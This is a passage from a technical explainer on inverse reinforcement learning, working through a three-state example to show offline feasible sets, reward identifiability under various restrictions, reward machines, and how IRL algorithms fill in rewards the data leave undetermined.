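This rules out any explanation in which the expert accepts less reward now to get more later. In an earlier example, an agent stayed in state 3 for a reward of 0, although moving to state 1 would have earned it 4, because state 1 was a bad state to be in. That reward is compatible with the agent's policy in the real environment, but an observer who doesn't know that the action worth 4 leads to state 1 can't be sure that it is. Lazzati and colleagues call the result a bitter lesson, since it brings IRL close to copying the expert's behaviour, with the same drawbacks. I think "close" is fair for the rewards one can be certain of. The super-feasible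 set still contains explanations in which the expert plans ahead, but one can't be sure from the data that they are right.

This changes if the observer knows a little about the environment. By Proposition 8.2, if the observer knows what one of the expert's unused actions does, and its effects differ from those of the expert's action, the sub-feasible set contains a reward that makes the unused action immediately better. Suppose the observer learns that action 2 leads from state 1 to state 2. Let that move have a reward of 1.4, let every action in state 2 have a reward of 0, and keep the true rewards otherwise. Wherever the actions in state 2 lead, state 2 is worth at most 1, half the value of state 1 or 3. Taking action 2 in state 1 is then worth at most 1.4 + ½ = 1.9. Moving to state 3 gives an immediate reward of only 1 but is worth 2 in total, so the observer can be certain of a reward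 under which the agent passes up a larger immediate reward.

### Estimating the two sets

The sets above describe what an observer could learn from unlimited recordings. With finitely many recordings, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from counts. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), the first of two algorithms in *Offline Inverse RL*, lists the states the expert visits and what the expert does there, estimates the transition probabilities from the behavioural policy's recordings, and computes both sets as if these estimates were exact.

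Both sets usually contain infinitely many rewards, so IRLO checks whether a proposed reward belongs to each set rather than listing them all. It computes the highest and lowest Q-values that any environment consistent with the estimates allows, then compares the expert's action with the others. This takes time proportional to HS²A, where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

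How many recordings does this need? Lazzati and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by its average over what the behavioural policy visits plus its maximum over what it never visits. They add this up over the steps and divide by the largest entry of either reward, so that the size of the rewards does not matter. To bring both sets within a distance ε of the correct ones with probability 1 − δ, IRLO needs a number of behavioural recordings of at most the order of

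H³ZL(L + S_max)/ε²

where L = ln(1/δ), Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy reaches, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. This leaves out slowly growing factors and a separate term for seeing every such combination at least once.

The number of expert recordings needed does not depend on ε, because one observation per state and step is again enough for an expert that never varies its choice. Observing every state the expert visits can still take many recordings. If the expert visits a state in 1% of its attempts, about 300 recordings are needed for a 95% chance of seeing that state at least once.

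IRLO's weakness is that it treats its estimates as exact. Suppose the reward is correct in states 1 and 3 and has the row (2.95, 0, 0) in state 2, and the behavioural policy has tried action 1 in state 2 ten times, reaching state 1 every time. IRLO then estimates that the action always leads to state 1. This makes state 2 worth 3.95, just below the limit of 4, so the reward counts as certainly compatible. But if the action actually led back to state 2 with probability 10%, state 2 would be worth 4.05 and the detour would be worthwhile. In that case, all ten tries would still lead to state 1 about 35% of the time.

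The second algorithm, PIRLO (P for "pessimistic"), allows for this. It puts a margin of error around the estimated probabilities, wide enough to include the true ones with high probability. It counts a reward as certainly compatible only if the reward passes for every environment within the margin, and as certainly incompatible only if it fails for every one. In the example, PIRLO would leave the reward undecided until more tries had narrowed the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set contains PIRLO's smaller set and lies inside its larger one. IRLO has no such guarantee for finite data.

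An algorithm could meet this guarantee trivially by returning the empty set and the set of all rewards, so Lazzati and colleagues require accuracy as well. The bound on the number of behavioural recordings then gains a second term, of the order of

H⁶L(L + S_max)/(ρε²)

where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy visits any of the expert's state-action pairs. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this term by 64, compared with 8 for the explicit H³ in the first. These are upper bounds, however, and nobody has matched them with lower bounds for this setting, so the guarantee may be cheaper than they suggest.

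PIRLO also uses an approximation to stay fast. Checking a reward exactly would require evaluating the expert's action and the alternative in the same possible environment, which is a hard optimisation problem. PIRLO allows a different environment for each evaluation. This shrinks the smaller set and enlarges the larger one, so the guarantee still holds, but more rewards remain undecided. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the result as a sanity check on rewards that other IRL algorithms produce, and they applied it to recordings of highway driving.

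Zhao, Wang and Bai studied offline IRL in 2023. According to Lazzati and colleagues, they kept the old feasible set, which requires the policy to be optimal in every state, and were pessimistic about each entry of the reward instead of about membership of the set. Their method returns rewards for which the expert is nearly optimal, provided the behavioural policy is close enough to the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues object that this condition shouldn't be necessary, because anyone who has seen the expert's actions can make them optimal with a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for everything else.

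The objection is correct, but that reward only restates the observed actions. By Proposition 8.1, an observer with no other data is limited to rewards of this kind, and finding a more interesting one again requires a behavioural policy that explores. The sample sizes in the two papers are hard to compare because each paper measures the error between rewards differently.

### Degrees of compatibility without full coverage

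The later paper *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of the expert's shortfall in return. An observer might hope to estimate this shortfall from offline recordings, even when they can't decide whether it is exactly zero.

Theorem 6.1 of Lazzati and colleagues shows that the expert's shortfall, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, cannot in general be estimated accurately from the recordings. The proof compares two versions of a task with two steps and two actions. In both versions, the first action leads from the starting state to a poor state, where every action has a reward of 0. The second action leads to the same poor state in one version and to a good state, where every action has a reward of 1, in the other. Both actions in the starting state have a reward of 1. The expert and the behavioural policy always take the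 first action, so the recordings are identical in both versions. The expert loses nothing if the second action leads to the poor state and 1 if it leads to the good one, so any estimate of the shortfall is wrong by at least ½ in one of the versions.

The observer can sometimes still put a useful limit on the shortfall. Suppose the observer in the three-state example has seen only the expert, and a candidate reward is correct in states 1 and 3 but has the row (2.5, 0, 0) in state 2. In the real environment the expert loses nothing, since state 2 is worth 3½. In the least favourable environment consistent with the recordings, an agent could move to state 2 and collect 2.5 there forever. This would be worth 2½ from state 1, where the expert gets 2. So the observer can't tell whether the reward is feasible, but knows that the expert falls short by at most ½.

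For the offline setting, Lazzati and colleagues define robust versions of their measure, similar to the sub- and super-feasible sets. Their algorithm CATY-OFF-IRL estimates these from at most on the order of H⁴L(S + L)/(ε²d_min) behavioural recordings, where d_min reflects how well the recordings cover the environment. The same bound holds whether the expert is optimal or suboptimal by an amount within a known range, but only for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their online method, which can explore, also handles some environments with very large state spaces. They leave an offline counterpart to future work because their notion of coverage does not extend to such environments.

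## When the reward is restricted in advance

In the cases so far, the reward could be any table of nine numbers. Observers often know more, for example that a firm earns nothing from a market it stays out of, or that a commuter cares only about time and cost. Such knowledge links the states, so the observer can no longer work out the compatible Q-values one state at a time. A choice in one state can reveal something about an unobserved state. For the same reason, some policies are no longer consistent with any allowed reward.

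### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the reward depends on where the agent is but not on what it does there, so that r(s,j) = R(s). In the three-state example, Q(s,j) is then R(s) + ½V(j). Since R(s) is the same for all three actions, the best action is to move to the state with the highest value, and

A(s,j) = ½(V(j) − max V)

where max V is the largest of the three values. The right-hand side does not contain s, so all three rows of A are identical. An observer who knows one row knows the other two.

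Let the observer know the noisy policy in state 1 only, with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ and η = ln 2. The advantages there are (−1, −1, 0), so V(3) is 2 higher than V(1) and V(2). The best move from every state is to state 3, which gives V(s) = R(s) + ½V(3). The rewards therefore differ by the same amounts as the values. If c is the reward in state 3, then

R = (c − 2, c − 2, c)

One row of the policy fixes the reward in all three states, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Without the restriction, the same row would leave seven of the nine dimensions of the reward free. The result is the same if the agent maximises entropy as well as reward.

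The true reward in the example is 1 for moving to state 3, which depends on the action, so the restriction is strictly false, but this does no harm here. With c = 2, the agent gets 2 for being in state 3, but it gets this one step after deciding to go there, so the reward is worth 1 at the time of the decision. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, with φ = (0, 0, 2). In any environment, shaping with φ = g/γ turns a reward g(s') for reaching a state into a reward g(s)/γ for being in it.

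For an optimal agent, one row of the policy determines the behaviour in every state but not the sizes of the rewards. If the agent always moves from state 1 to state 3, then R(3) is the largest reward, and the agent must move to state 3 from the other states too. Only three of the 27 single-action policies are strictly optimal for some state-only reward: always moving to state 1, always moving to state 2, and always moving to state 3. In Ng and Russell's inequalities, a state-only reward R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. The remaining condition, P_a V ≤ P_π V, means that no action may lead to next states with a higher average value than the agent's own action does.

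One row is enough here because every state is one move away from state 1. The observer can compare the values of two states only if the agent has had to choose between them. Cao and colleagues turn this into a general condition for an observer who knows the whole noisy policy. They call two states linked if there is a state from which one action can lead to the first and another action to the second, and they extend the links through chains. If the transitions are deterministic, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. (When the observer knows only part of the policy, only choices in the observed states create links.)

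The condition can fail in ordinary environments. Suppose a courier spends every day at one of two depots and every night at one of two hotels, with a discount factor of ½ for each step between day and night. If we add 1 to the reward at each depot and subtract 2 from the reward at each hotel, the 2 lost each night is discounted to 1 and cancels the 1 gained the day before. The observer can learn which depot and which hotel the courier prefers, but not whether the courier prefers days to nights.

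For random transitions, Cao and colleagues prove the same result under a stronger condition on the actions, which is that each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case in which the result fails. Every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. An entropy-maximising agent can't affect how often it reaches that state, so it acts completely at random, as it would if every state had the same reward.

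### Policies that no state-only reward explains

Suppose that the agent moves from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ as before, but from state 2 with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. No state-only reward can produce both rows, because the first would require V(3) to be the largest value and the second would require V(1) to be.

For entropy-maximising agents, Cao and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives the general test. Pick a reference action b. A state-only reward exists exactly when some table of values v satisfies

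ln[π(s,a)/π(s,b)]/η = γ(E[v(s') after a] − E[v(s') after b])

for every state s and every action a. In the example this makes six equations with only two unknowns, the differences between the three values. Four conditions are left over, and they require the rows for states 2 and 3 to equal the row for state 1.

A failed test shows that something in the model is wrong, but not what. The reward may depend on the action, or the observer may be mistaken about where the actions lead. The agent's noise may also vary from state to state, which makes the rows differ even if the reward depends only on the state.

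Estimated policies almost always fail, because frequencies from a finite sample will not satisfy four equations exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest taking the values that come closest in the least-squares sense. If state 3 shows ¼, ¼ and ½, like state 1, this amounts to averaging the log-ratios over the three states. Putting the resulting values into the entropy formula gives, up to a constant:

| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
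|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 1⅓ | 1⅔ |
| State 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ | 0 |
| State 3 | 1⅔ | 2 | 2⅓ |

This reward reproduces all three rows of the policy exactly, as any choice of values would, but it still depends on the action, most of all in state 2. An observer who required a state-only reward could average each row of this one, which gives 1⅓, ⅔ and 2. An agent with the averaged reward would move to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.26 and 0.41 from every state, which matches none of the three observed rows.

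The test also needs more than one observed row. An observer who has seen only state 1 will predict ¼, ¼ and ½ for state 2 whatever the agent does there, and the data will not show whether that prediction is wrong.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

Restricting how the reward changes over time can also help identify it. Kim and colleagues study entropy-maximising agents that act for a fixed number of steps with the same reward function at each step. Such an agent's policy may still change as the last step approaches, and that change provides information about the reward.

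Take two agents with η = ln 2 that make two moves each and receive nothing afterwards. One gets 1 for moving to state 3, and the other gets 2 whenever it makes a move from state 3:

| Reward | First move | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for moving to state 3 | ¼, ¼, ½ | ¼, ¼, ½ |
| 2 for being in state 3 | ¼, ¼, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

These agents' rewards differ only by shaping, so their behavior could not distinguish them if there were no deadline. With a deadline, the second agent has no reason to prefer state 3 on its last move, because the episode ends before it can collect the reward there. The shaping rewards in the earlier argument no longer cancel completely. Over T steps they add up to φ(s₀) − γ^T φ(s_T), and the last term depends on the agent's final state.

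To recover the reward, the observer compares the first and last moves from the same state. The immediate reward affects both in the same way, so any difference between their log-probabilities comes from the value of the next state. For the second agent, the comparison shows that state 3 is worth 2 more than the others before the last move. The last move then gives the reward, because no future value affects it.

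Kim and colleagues distinguish weak from strong identifiability. A reward is weakly identifiable if the policy determines the total reward of every path from a given start, up to a constant. They prove that this always holds when transitions are deterministic and there is one starting state, because the agent then follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A reward is strongly identifiable if the policy determines the reward of each action in each state, up to a constant. This requires paths varied enough for the observer to work out the individual rewards from the totals.

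Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to any known reward at the deadline. They show that the agent must be able to reach every state after the same number of steps. The courier example doesn't meet this condition, because the courier can never be at a depot and a hotel at the same time of day. They also give sufficient horizons. If the transitions are deterministic, the starting state has an action that stays there, and every other state is at most d moves away, then d + 1 moves are enough. In the three-state example d is 1, so two moves are enough, as in the table. In another three-state environment, where A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B, their construction needs seven moves.

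### Rewards built from features

In large environments, observers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. For example, a commuter's reward might be one weight times the minutes spent plus another times the fare. The observer then has to infer only the weights, however many states there are.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent gets p for each move that ends in state 3, including staying there, and pays t for each move that changes its state. The true reward has p = 1 and t = 0. Either number could be negative, and a negative t would mean that the agent enjoys travelling. Now suppose an optimal agent starts in state 1, moves to state 3 and stays. Its behaviour implies two inequalities:

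- Going to state 3 at once is worth 2p − t. Waiting one step in state 1 first is worth half of that, so p ≥ ½t.
- Staying in state 3 is worth 2p. A trip to state 1 and back is worth −t + ½(2p − t) = p − 1½t, so p ≥ −1½t.

Each inequality restricts the weights (p, t) to a half-space, which here is the part of the plane on one side of a line through the origin. Each inequality still gives a half-space with any number of features, because the value of a fixed course of action is a weighted sum of its discounted feature counts.

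This observer has never seen the agent in state 2. When rewards were unrestricted, any action there could be optimal. Under the restriction, moving to state 3 must be optimal, because the two inequalities imply that it is at least as good as staying in state 2 or going to state 1. Detours through state 2 add another half-space for each way the agent might continue from there, but these constraints all follow from the same two inequalities.

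Some demonstrations are therefore more informative than others. If the agent starts in state 3, it stays there, but so would an agent with p = 0 and t = 1, because it dislikes travelling. That agent would also stay in state 1 if it started there. If all directions of (p, t) are equally likely beforehand, a demonstration from state 3 is consistent with about 42% of them. One from state 1 is consistent with about 27%, all of which have the same optimal policy, apart from ties at the boundary. A teacher who can give only one demonstration should start it in state 1 or state 2, because the agent then travels to state 3, which shows that the journey is worthwhile.

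The same reasoning reduces the work of checking an agent whose weights are unknown. To confirm that "always move to state 3" is optimal for it, a tester would normally need six comparisons, two in each state. Here the tester only needs to check that the agent prefers moving to state 3 over staying in state 1, and staying in state 3 over going to state 1, because the other four results follow from these two. But this shortcut can fail if the list of features leaves something out. An agent with a special liking for moving from state 2 to state 1 would pass both comparisons and then behave differently in state 2.

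### One changed action

Suppose the observer does see state 2, and the agent moves from there to state 1 before going on to state 3. This is optimal only if p ≤ −½t. Together with p ≥ ½t and p ≥ −1½t, this condition leaves only p = t = 0, so changing one action has reduced a wide wedge of possible weights to the zero reward.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes the feasible set as unstable for this reason. The paper studies linear MDPs, in which both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in the features. By its Proposition 3.1, only the zero reward is feasible if, at every step of the task, no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from the features of the actions the expert avoids.

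Because of this instability, learning the feasible set takes many observations of the expert. In Lazzati and colleagues' proof, an expert makes a single decision in one of S states. The reward is θ for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in every state. If the expert takes action 1 everywhere, any θ of at least 0 is compatible. If it takes action 2 in just one state, only θ = 0 is compatible. An observer who has not looked at that state can't tell the two cases apart, so the number of observations must grow in proportion to S, even if the observer can choose which states to look at.

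This result differs from the previous example, in which two states settled the third, because the two treat the zero reward differently. The expert that takes action 2 in one state is optimal only because Lazzati and colleagues use the weak reading, which allows θ = 0. Under the strict reading, an agent that plays only action 1 in one state must have a positive θ, so it plays action 1 everywhere and one observation is enough. The observer can use the restriction to infer the expert's actions in unseen states only after ruling out rewards that make every policy optimal.

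Lazzati and colleagues also ask whether the expert's choice in one state can be inferred from its choices in similar states. If the features of the expert's chosen action vary smoothly across states, the observer can sample a grid of states and infer the expert's choices in between, provided that the grid is fine enough to tell the actions apart. Assuming only that each action has similar features in nearby states is not enough, since the expert might still choose differently in them. The smoothness assumption concerns the policy as well as the environment, and in a continuous state space the required grid may be impossibly fine.

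If the observer already knows the expert's policy everywhere, the difficulty disappears. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose episode requirement doesn't involve the number of states. It needs at most on the order of H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes, up to slowly growing factors, where H is the number of steps, d the number of features, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure.

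Their measure of the expert's shortfall also avoids the difficulty. If the expert takes the wrong action in one of S equally likely states, it loses only θ/S on average, so a positive θ remains almost perfectly compatible with its behavior. Real demonstrators make occasional mistakes, so this is a more sensible conclusion than that they want nothing.

### One action with a known reward

The observer may know the reward of one action instead of restricting the whole table. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) calls this an anchor action. Its usual example is doing nothing, as when a firm stays out of a market and typically earns zero from it.

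Suppose the observer of the three-state example knows that r(s,1) = 0 in every state and also knows the full noisy policy, with ¼, ¼ and ½ in every row. The advantage of action 1 is then −1 everywhere, and the reward formula for action 1 becomes

0 = V(s) − ½V(1) − 1

This gives V(1) = V(2) = V(3) = 2. With these values, the formula returns the true reward, (0, 0, 1) in every row, with no constant left undetermined.

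Geng and colleagues use the same idea for entropy-maximising agents. Their method estimates the policy, then the Q-function, then the reward, hence the name PQR. In the example it works as follows:

- An action with probability ¼ has a soft Q-value 2 below the soft value of its state. Action 1 leads to state 1 and has no reward, so Q(1,1) = ½(Q(1,1) + 2), which gives 2. The same value holds for action 1 in the other states.
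- Action 3 is twice as likely as action 1, so its soft Q-value is 1 higher, which makes it 3.
- Each state has a soft value of 2 + 2 = 4, so the reward for moving to state 3 is 3 − ½ · 4 = 1.

The first step amounts to evaluating an agent with only one available action, which is much easier than solving the original problem. Geng and colleagues credit the economists Hotz and Miller (1993) with the idea of expressing values through choice probabilities. Geng and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward uniquely if the policy estimate is accurate and the transition probabilities are known.

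When the transitions are unknown, the method learns the anchor's Q-values from the recorded steps at which the agent took the anchor action, so an action the agent rarely takes makes a poor anchor. A tiny probability also has a large negative logarithm, so small errors in the probability matter a great deal. Geng and colleagues suggest capping such probabilities.

The data can never contradict an anchor. In the example it adds three equations, one per state, to a problem with exactly three free values, so every noisy policy has one solution. A state-only reward must meet four further conditions, so it can fail to fit the policy. A wrong anchor therefore goes unnoticed. If action 1 really had a reward of −1 in state 3, the reward rows behind the observed policy would be (0, 0, 1½), (0, 0, 1½) and (−1, −1, ½), but the observer would still infer (0, 0, 1) in all three rows. The two tables differ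 by shaping, so the mistake does not change the ranking of policies in this environment, though it may matter in another.

The anchor is also less help with gaps. Suppose the observer knows the noisy policy in states 1 and 3 but nothing about it in state 2. The equations for states 1 and 3 still give V(1) = V(3) = 2. In state 2 the advantage of action 1 is unknown, and the anchor gives only

V(2) = 1 − A(2,1)

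Since advantages are never positive, V(2) is at least 1, with no upper limit. The reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 is

r(1,2) = 1 − ½V(2)

so it could be ½ or anything lower, and the same goes for r(3,2).

In the entropy model, the observer needs only one more probability, π(2,1), to determine r(1,2) and r(3,2). This is how often the agent takes action 1 in state 2, and it fixes the soft value of that state at 2 − log₂ π(2,1). The observer would need the rest of the policy's row for state 2 only to determine the rewards in that state.

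### Records that stop too early

A record can be complete for every state but end before the last period the agent plans for. Economists call repeated observations of the same people or firms a panel, and a short panel might cover workers' job choices from age 25 to 35. A worker who chooses a low-paid traineeship at 35 does so for its benefits in later years, which the record does not cover.

Suppose the rewards in the three-state example may change from one period to the next, except that action 1 always has a reward of 0. The observer knows the full noisy policy in every recorded period. If V' stands for the values in the following period, the reward formula gives

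r(s,j) = A(s,j) − A(s,1) − ½[V'(j) − V'(1)]

In the last recorded period the observer doesn't know V', so the rewards for moving to states 2 and 3 could be anything. An unobserved state causes the same problem, but here every state in the next period is unobserved.

Whether the damage spreads to earlier periods depends on what the anchor action does. In the example, action 1 leads to state 1 from everywhere. Two agents that start in different states and both take it end up in the same place, so whatever happens later adds the same amount to both values and cancels. The next period's policy alone then gives

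V'(j) − V'(1) = A'(1,1) − A'(j,1)

where A' stands for that period's advantages. The observer can recover the rewards in every recorded period except the last.

If action 1 instead left the agent where it was, the two agents would stay apart and the unknown future would affect the inferred reward in every period. Suppose that, after the record ends, one state is worth 8 more than another and the observer wrongly assumes they are equal. The inferred reward for moving between them is then wrong by 4 in the last recorded period, by 2 in the one before, and by 1 in the one before that. The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each earlier period, so a long record makes the early rewards nearly exact, but the record would have to be longer if the agent were more patient.

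The observer can avoid the problem by assuming that the rewards never change, since the earlier periods then provide the information missing from the last one. If some action always leads to state 1, two recorded periods are enough. Constant rewards may be a strong assumption for workers between 25 and 35, because what people want from a job tends to change with age.

### Rewards that depend on history

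All the rewards so far depend only on the current state and action. But for a guard who has to visit four rooms in order, entering room C is worth something only after visiting room B. If the record leaves out how far the round has progressed, the guard's choices look random.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) represents such goals with a reward machine, a small diagram of nodes that tracks progress. Each state of the environment has a label, such as the name of a room. Each new label moves the machine to its next node and produces a reward that depends on the label and the current node. The agent knows which node the machine is in, but the observer sees neither the node nor the reward.

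The observer instead knows the agent's action probabilities for each state and each history of labels, up to a maximum length that Shehab and colleagues call the depth. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Their method collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes. It starts with one node and adds more until a solution exists, then uses ordinary IRL to find rewards for that machine.

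Histories can be arbitrarily long, so a machine might fit everything up to the known depth and then go wrong. Theorem 1 of Shehab and colleagues rules this out if the depth is at least

(number of states) × (largest possible number of nodes)²

In the proof, two candidate machines run side by side. They and the environment have no more combined states than the depth limit, so any longer history visits some combined state twice. Removing the loop between the two visits gives a shorter history with the same ending. Any difference from the agent's behaviour therefore also appears in a history within the depth limit. For three environment states and two nodes per machine, a depth of 12 is enough.

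In their experiments, which assume an entropy-maximising agent, much smaller depths were usually enough:

| Task | States | Known depth | Depth in the theorem | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | 256 | The true one, up to renaming of nodes |
| The same with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 144 | The true one, up to renaming of nodes |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | The true one, up to renaming of nodes |
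| Reach two arrangements and avoid a third | 60 | 8 | 960 | More than 1,000 |

(The theorem's depths assume at most three nodes for the third task and four for the others.)

The last task has a limit that more depth would not remove. A robot that stacks the blocks correctly gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement on the way, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. An observer who sees only the behaviour after that point can't tell success from failure. When Shehab and colleagues allowed only three nodes instead of four, they found only one machine, up to renaming, that also fits the behaviour.

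For this reason, the theorem guarantees only a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one in that environment. A machine with one node is an ordinary reward, and in that case the guarantee leaves the usual ambiguity of IRL. The method also needs the exact probabilities after every history, and the number of histories grows quickly. In the first task, it had to distinguish between the two histories in each of 168,341 pairs. Assuming that repeated labels do not matter, so that staying in a room changes nothing, reduced this to 7,264 pairs. Shehab and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations an observer would need to estimate the probabilities well enough.

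## How algorithms settle what the data leave open

Training an agent requires a single reward. Every algorithm that returns one fills in values that the data do not determine.

In Melo and colleagues' analysis, these numbers fall into two groups. The choice of the values V(s), which are free in every case, changes only the form of the reward, while the choice of the unknown advantages determines how an agent trained on that reward will act where nobody showed it what to do.

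An observer might know that an optimal agent moves from state 1 to state 3 and stays there, but never have seen it in state 2. Setting the unknown row of A to (−1, −1, 0) gives an agent that moves from state 2 to state 3, while setting it to (0, −1, −1) gives one that moves from state 2 to state 1.

### From counts to a reward

Melo and colleagues' procedure makes the two choices separately. The observer counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, turns the counts into probabilities, and takes their logarithms to get the advantages of a noisy agent. The observer then picks any V and computes the reward with the inverse Bellman equation. They tested this on a grid with four cells and five actions, using η = 2 and 20 sampled state-action pairs. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy.

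This test is small and easier than it looks, because the observer can recover the optimal policy by getting only the most frequent action right in each cell, even if it gets the sizes of the advantages wrong.

The test also shows why the procedure needs a rule for missing actions. Four cells and five actions make 20 combinations. If a sample of 20 had included them all, each would have appeared exactly once, and every action would have looked equally good. Any sample of 20 in which some actions appear more often than others in a cell must therefore miss at least one combination. A missing action has an estimated probability of zero, and ln 0 is minus infinity, so the formula gives it an infinitely negative reward.

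The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. The table below adds 1 to the counts in a state of the three-state example, with η = ln 2:

| Recorded moves to states 1, 2 and 3 | Smoothed probabilities | Inferred advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 |
| 100, 100, 100 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ½ | −1, −1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −3, −3, 0 |
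| 0, 0, 1023 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.998 | −10, −10, 0 |

In the first two rows, an observer who has never seen the state infers the same advantages as one who has watched the agent choose evenly among all three actions 300 times. Smoothing therefore treats a lack of data as evidence that the agent is indifferent. The last three rows have a related problem, since the agent always moves to state 3 and the inferred loss from a mistake grows only because the observer has watched for longer.

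Indifference between actions is a strong assumption about an unseen state. If the observer sets V = 2 everywhere, every action in state 2 gets a reward of 1. Staying in state 2 forever is then as good as staying in state 3, and an agent trained on this reward that slipped into state 2 might never leave. Users can't tell from the reward table that the row for state 2 is based on no data, so it helps to keep the counts next to the rewards.

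### Preferring small rewards

Many algorithms search for the reward directly, so they settle V and A in one step. An early example is Ng and Russell's linear program, which searches for a reward that depends only on the state. For each state, it measures how much better the agent's action is than the best alternative, judged by the value of the next state. It maximizes the sum of these margins minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, with a cap on the size of each reward.

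Let the cap be 1, and suppose that the observer has seen the agent move to state 3 from states 1 and 3 only. The margin in each of these two states is R(3) minus the larger of R(1) and R(2), so the program maximises

2[R(3) − max(R(1), R(2))] − λ(|R(1)| + |R(2)| + |R(3)|)

The answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Reward in states 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1, −1, 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
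| Above 2 | 0, 0, 0 |

The unseen state gets either the worst reward allowed or a neutral one, and the data don't determine which. Ng and Russell noticed that the reward suddenly drops to zero and suggested setting λ just below the point where this happens, which gives the simplest reward that still explains something. Here the choice between the first two rows is harmless, because a state-only reward makes moving to state 3 the best action from every state.

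When rewards can depend on the action, a preference for small rewards matters more. Suppose that the observer has settled the rewards in states 1 and 3 and leaves the three rewards in state 2 at zero, for lack of any reason to do otherwise. The rewards in states 1 and 3 could come in any of these forms, which are all shaped versions of one another:

| Rewards in states 1 and 3 | V(1) | V(3) | Best action in state 2 |
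|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for moving to state 3 | 2 | 2 | Moving to state 1 or 3 |
| −1 for moving to state 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| 2 for every move from state 3 | 2 | 4 | Moving to state 3 |
| (1, 2, 3) in state 1, (−1, 0, 1) in state 3 | 4 | 2 | Moving to state 1 |

All four forms explain the observed behaviour equally well but lead to four different conclusions about state 2. With zero reward in that state, an agent heads for the neighbour with the highest value, and shaping changes these values. So the choice of V is harmless only if the observer chooses A separately, as in Melo and colleagues' procedure. If an algorithm fills gaps with zeros instead, the agent's behaviour there depends on an arbitrary choice of form.

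### Prior probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the default explicit as a prior, a probability distribution over rewards. The observer updates it on the demonstrations with the noise formula. They suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked one around zero if most rewards are probably negligible, and one with most of its weight on low rewards and a little on high ones if the agent is probably heading for a goal.

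The distribution over rewards in an unseen state stays close to the prior. The demonstrations shift it slightly, because an agent would be unlikely to avoid state 2 if the rewards there were very high.

The updated distribution is still wide in state 2, so the observer can see that the data have not determined the reward there. Much of this information about uncertainty is lost if the algorithm reports only the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the average to choose a policy, with good reason. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward also has the highest return on average over the distribution. But with a prior centred on zero, the average reward in state 2 will be close to zero, and the agent's behaviour there will again depend on the form of the rewards elsewhere.

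### Falling back on another policy

An observer may find it easier to say how an agent would normally behave than which rewards are plausible. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias et al., 2011) starts from a baseline policy. Among the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' features, it looks for the one closest to the baseline's in relative entropy. The solution multiplies the baseline probability of each path by the exponential of its total reward.

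Suppose that the only feature is the number of moves to state 3, and that the demonstrations give each such move a weight of ln 2, which doubles a path's probability. If the baseline chooses uniformly, the agent's last move from state 2 has probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, although nobody has seen the agent there. If the baseline's probabilities in state 2 are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent's become 0.73, 0.09 and 0.18. The agent then usually moves from state 2 to state 1, mainly because the baseline does. If the baseline never takes an action, the learned policy won't either, however high the action's reward.

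Sampling paths with the baseline also lets the method work without a model of the environment, which many earlier methods required, as *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out. Boularias et al. report good policies from few demonstrations in simulated car racing, a grid world and a ball-in-a-cup task. However, *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) shows that a policy learned by matching features is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature counts when demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space.

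Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, begin by copying the expert. They fit a policy π to the demonstrations and then define the reward as

r(s,a) = ln[π(s,a)/ρ(s,a)]/η

where ρ is a reference policy. An action gets a positive reward if the expert takes it more often than the reference does. Far from the data, their fitted policy returns to the reference, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

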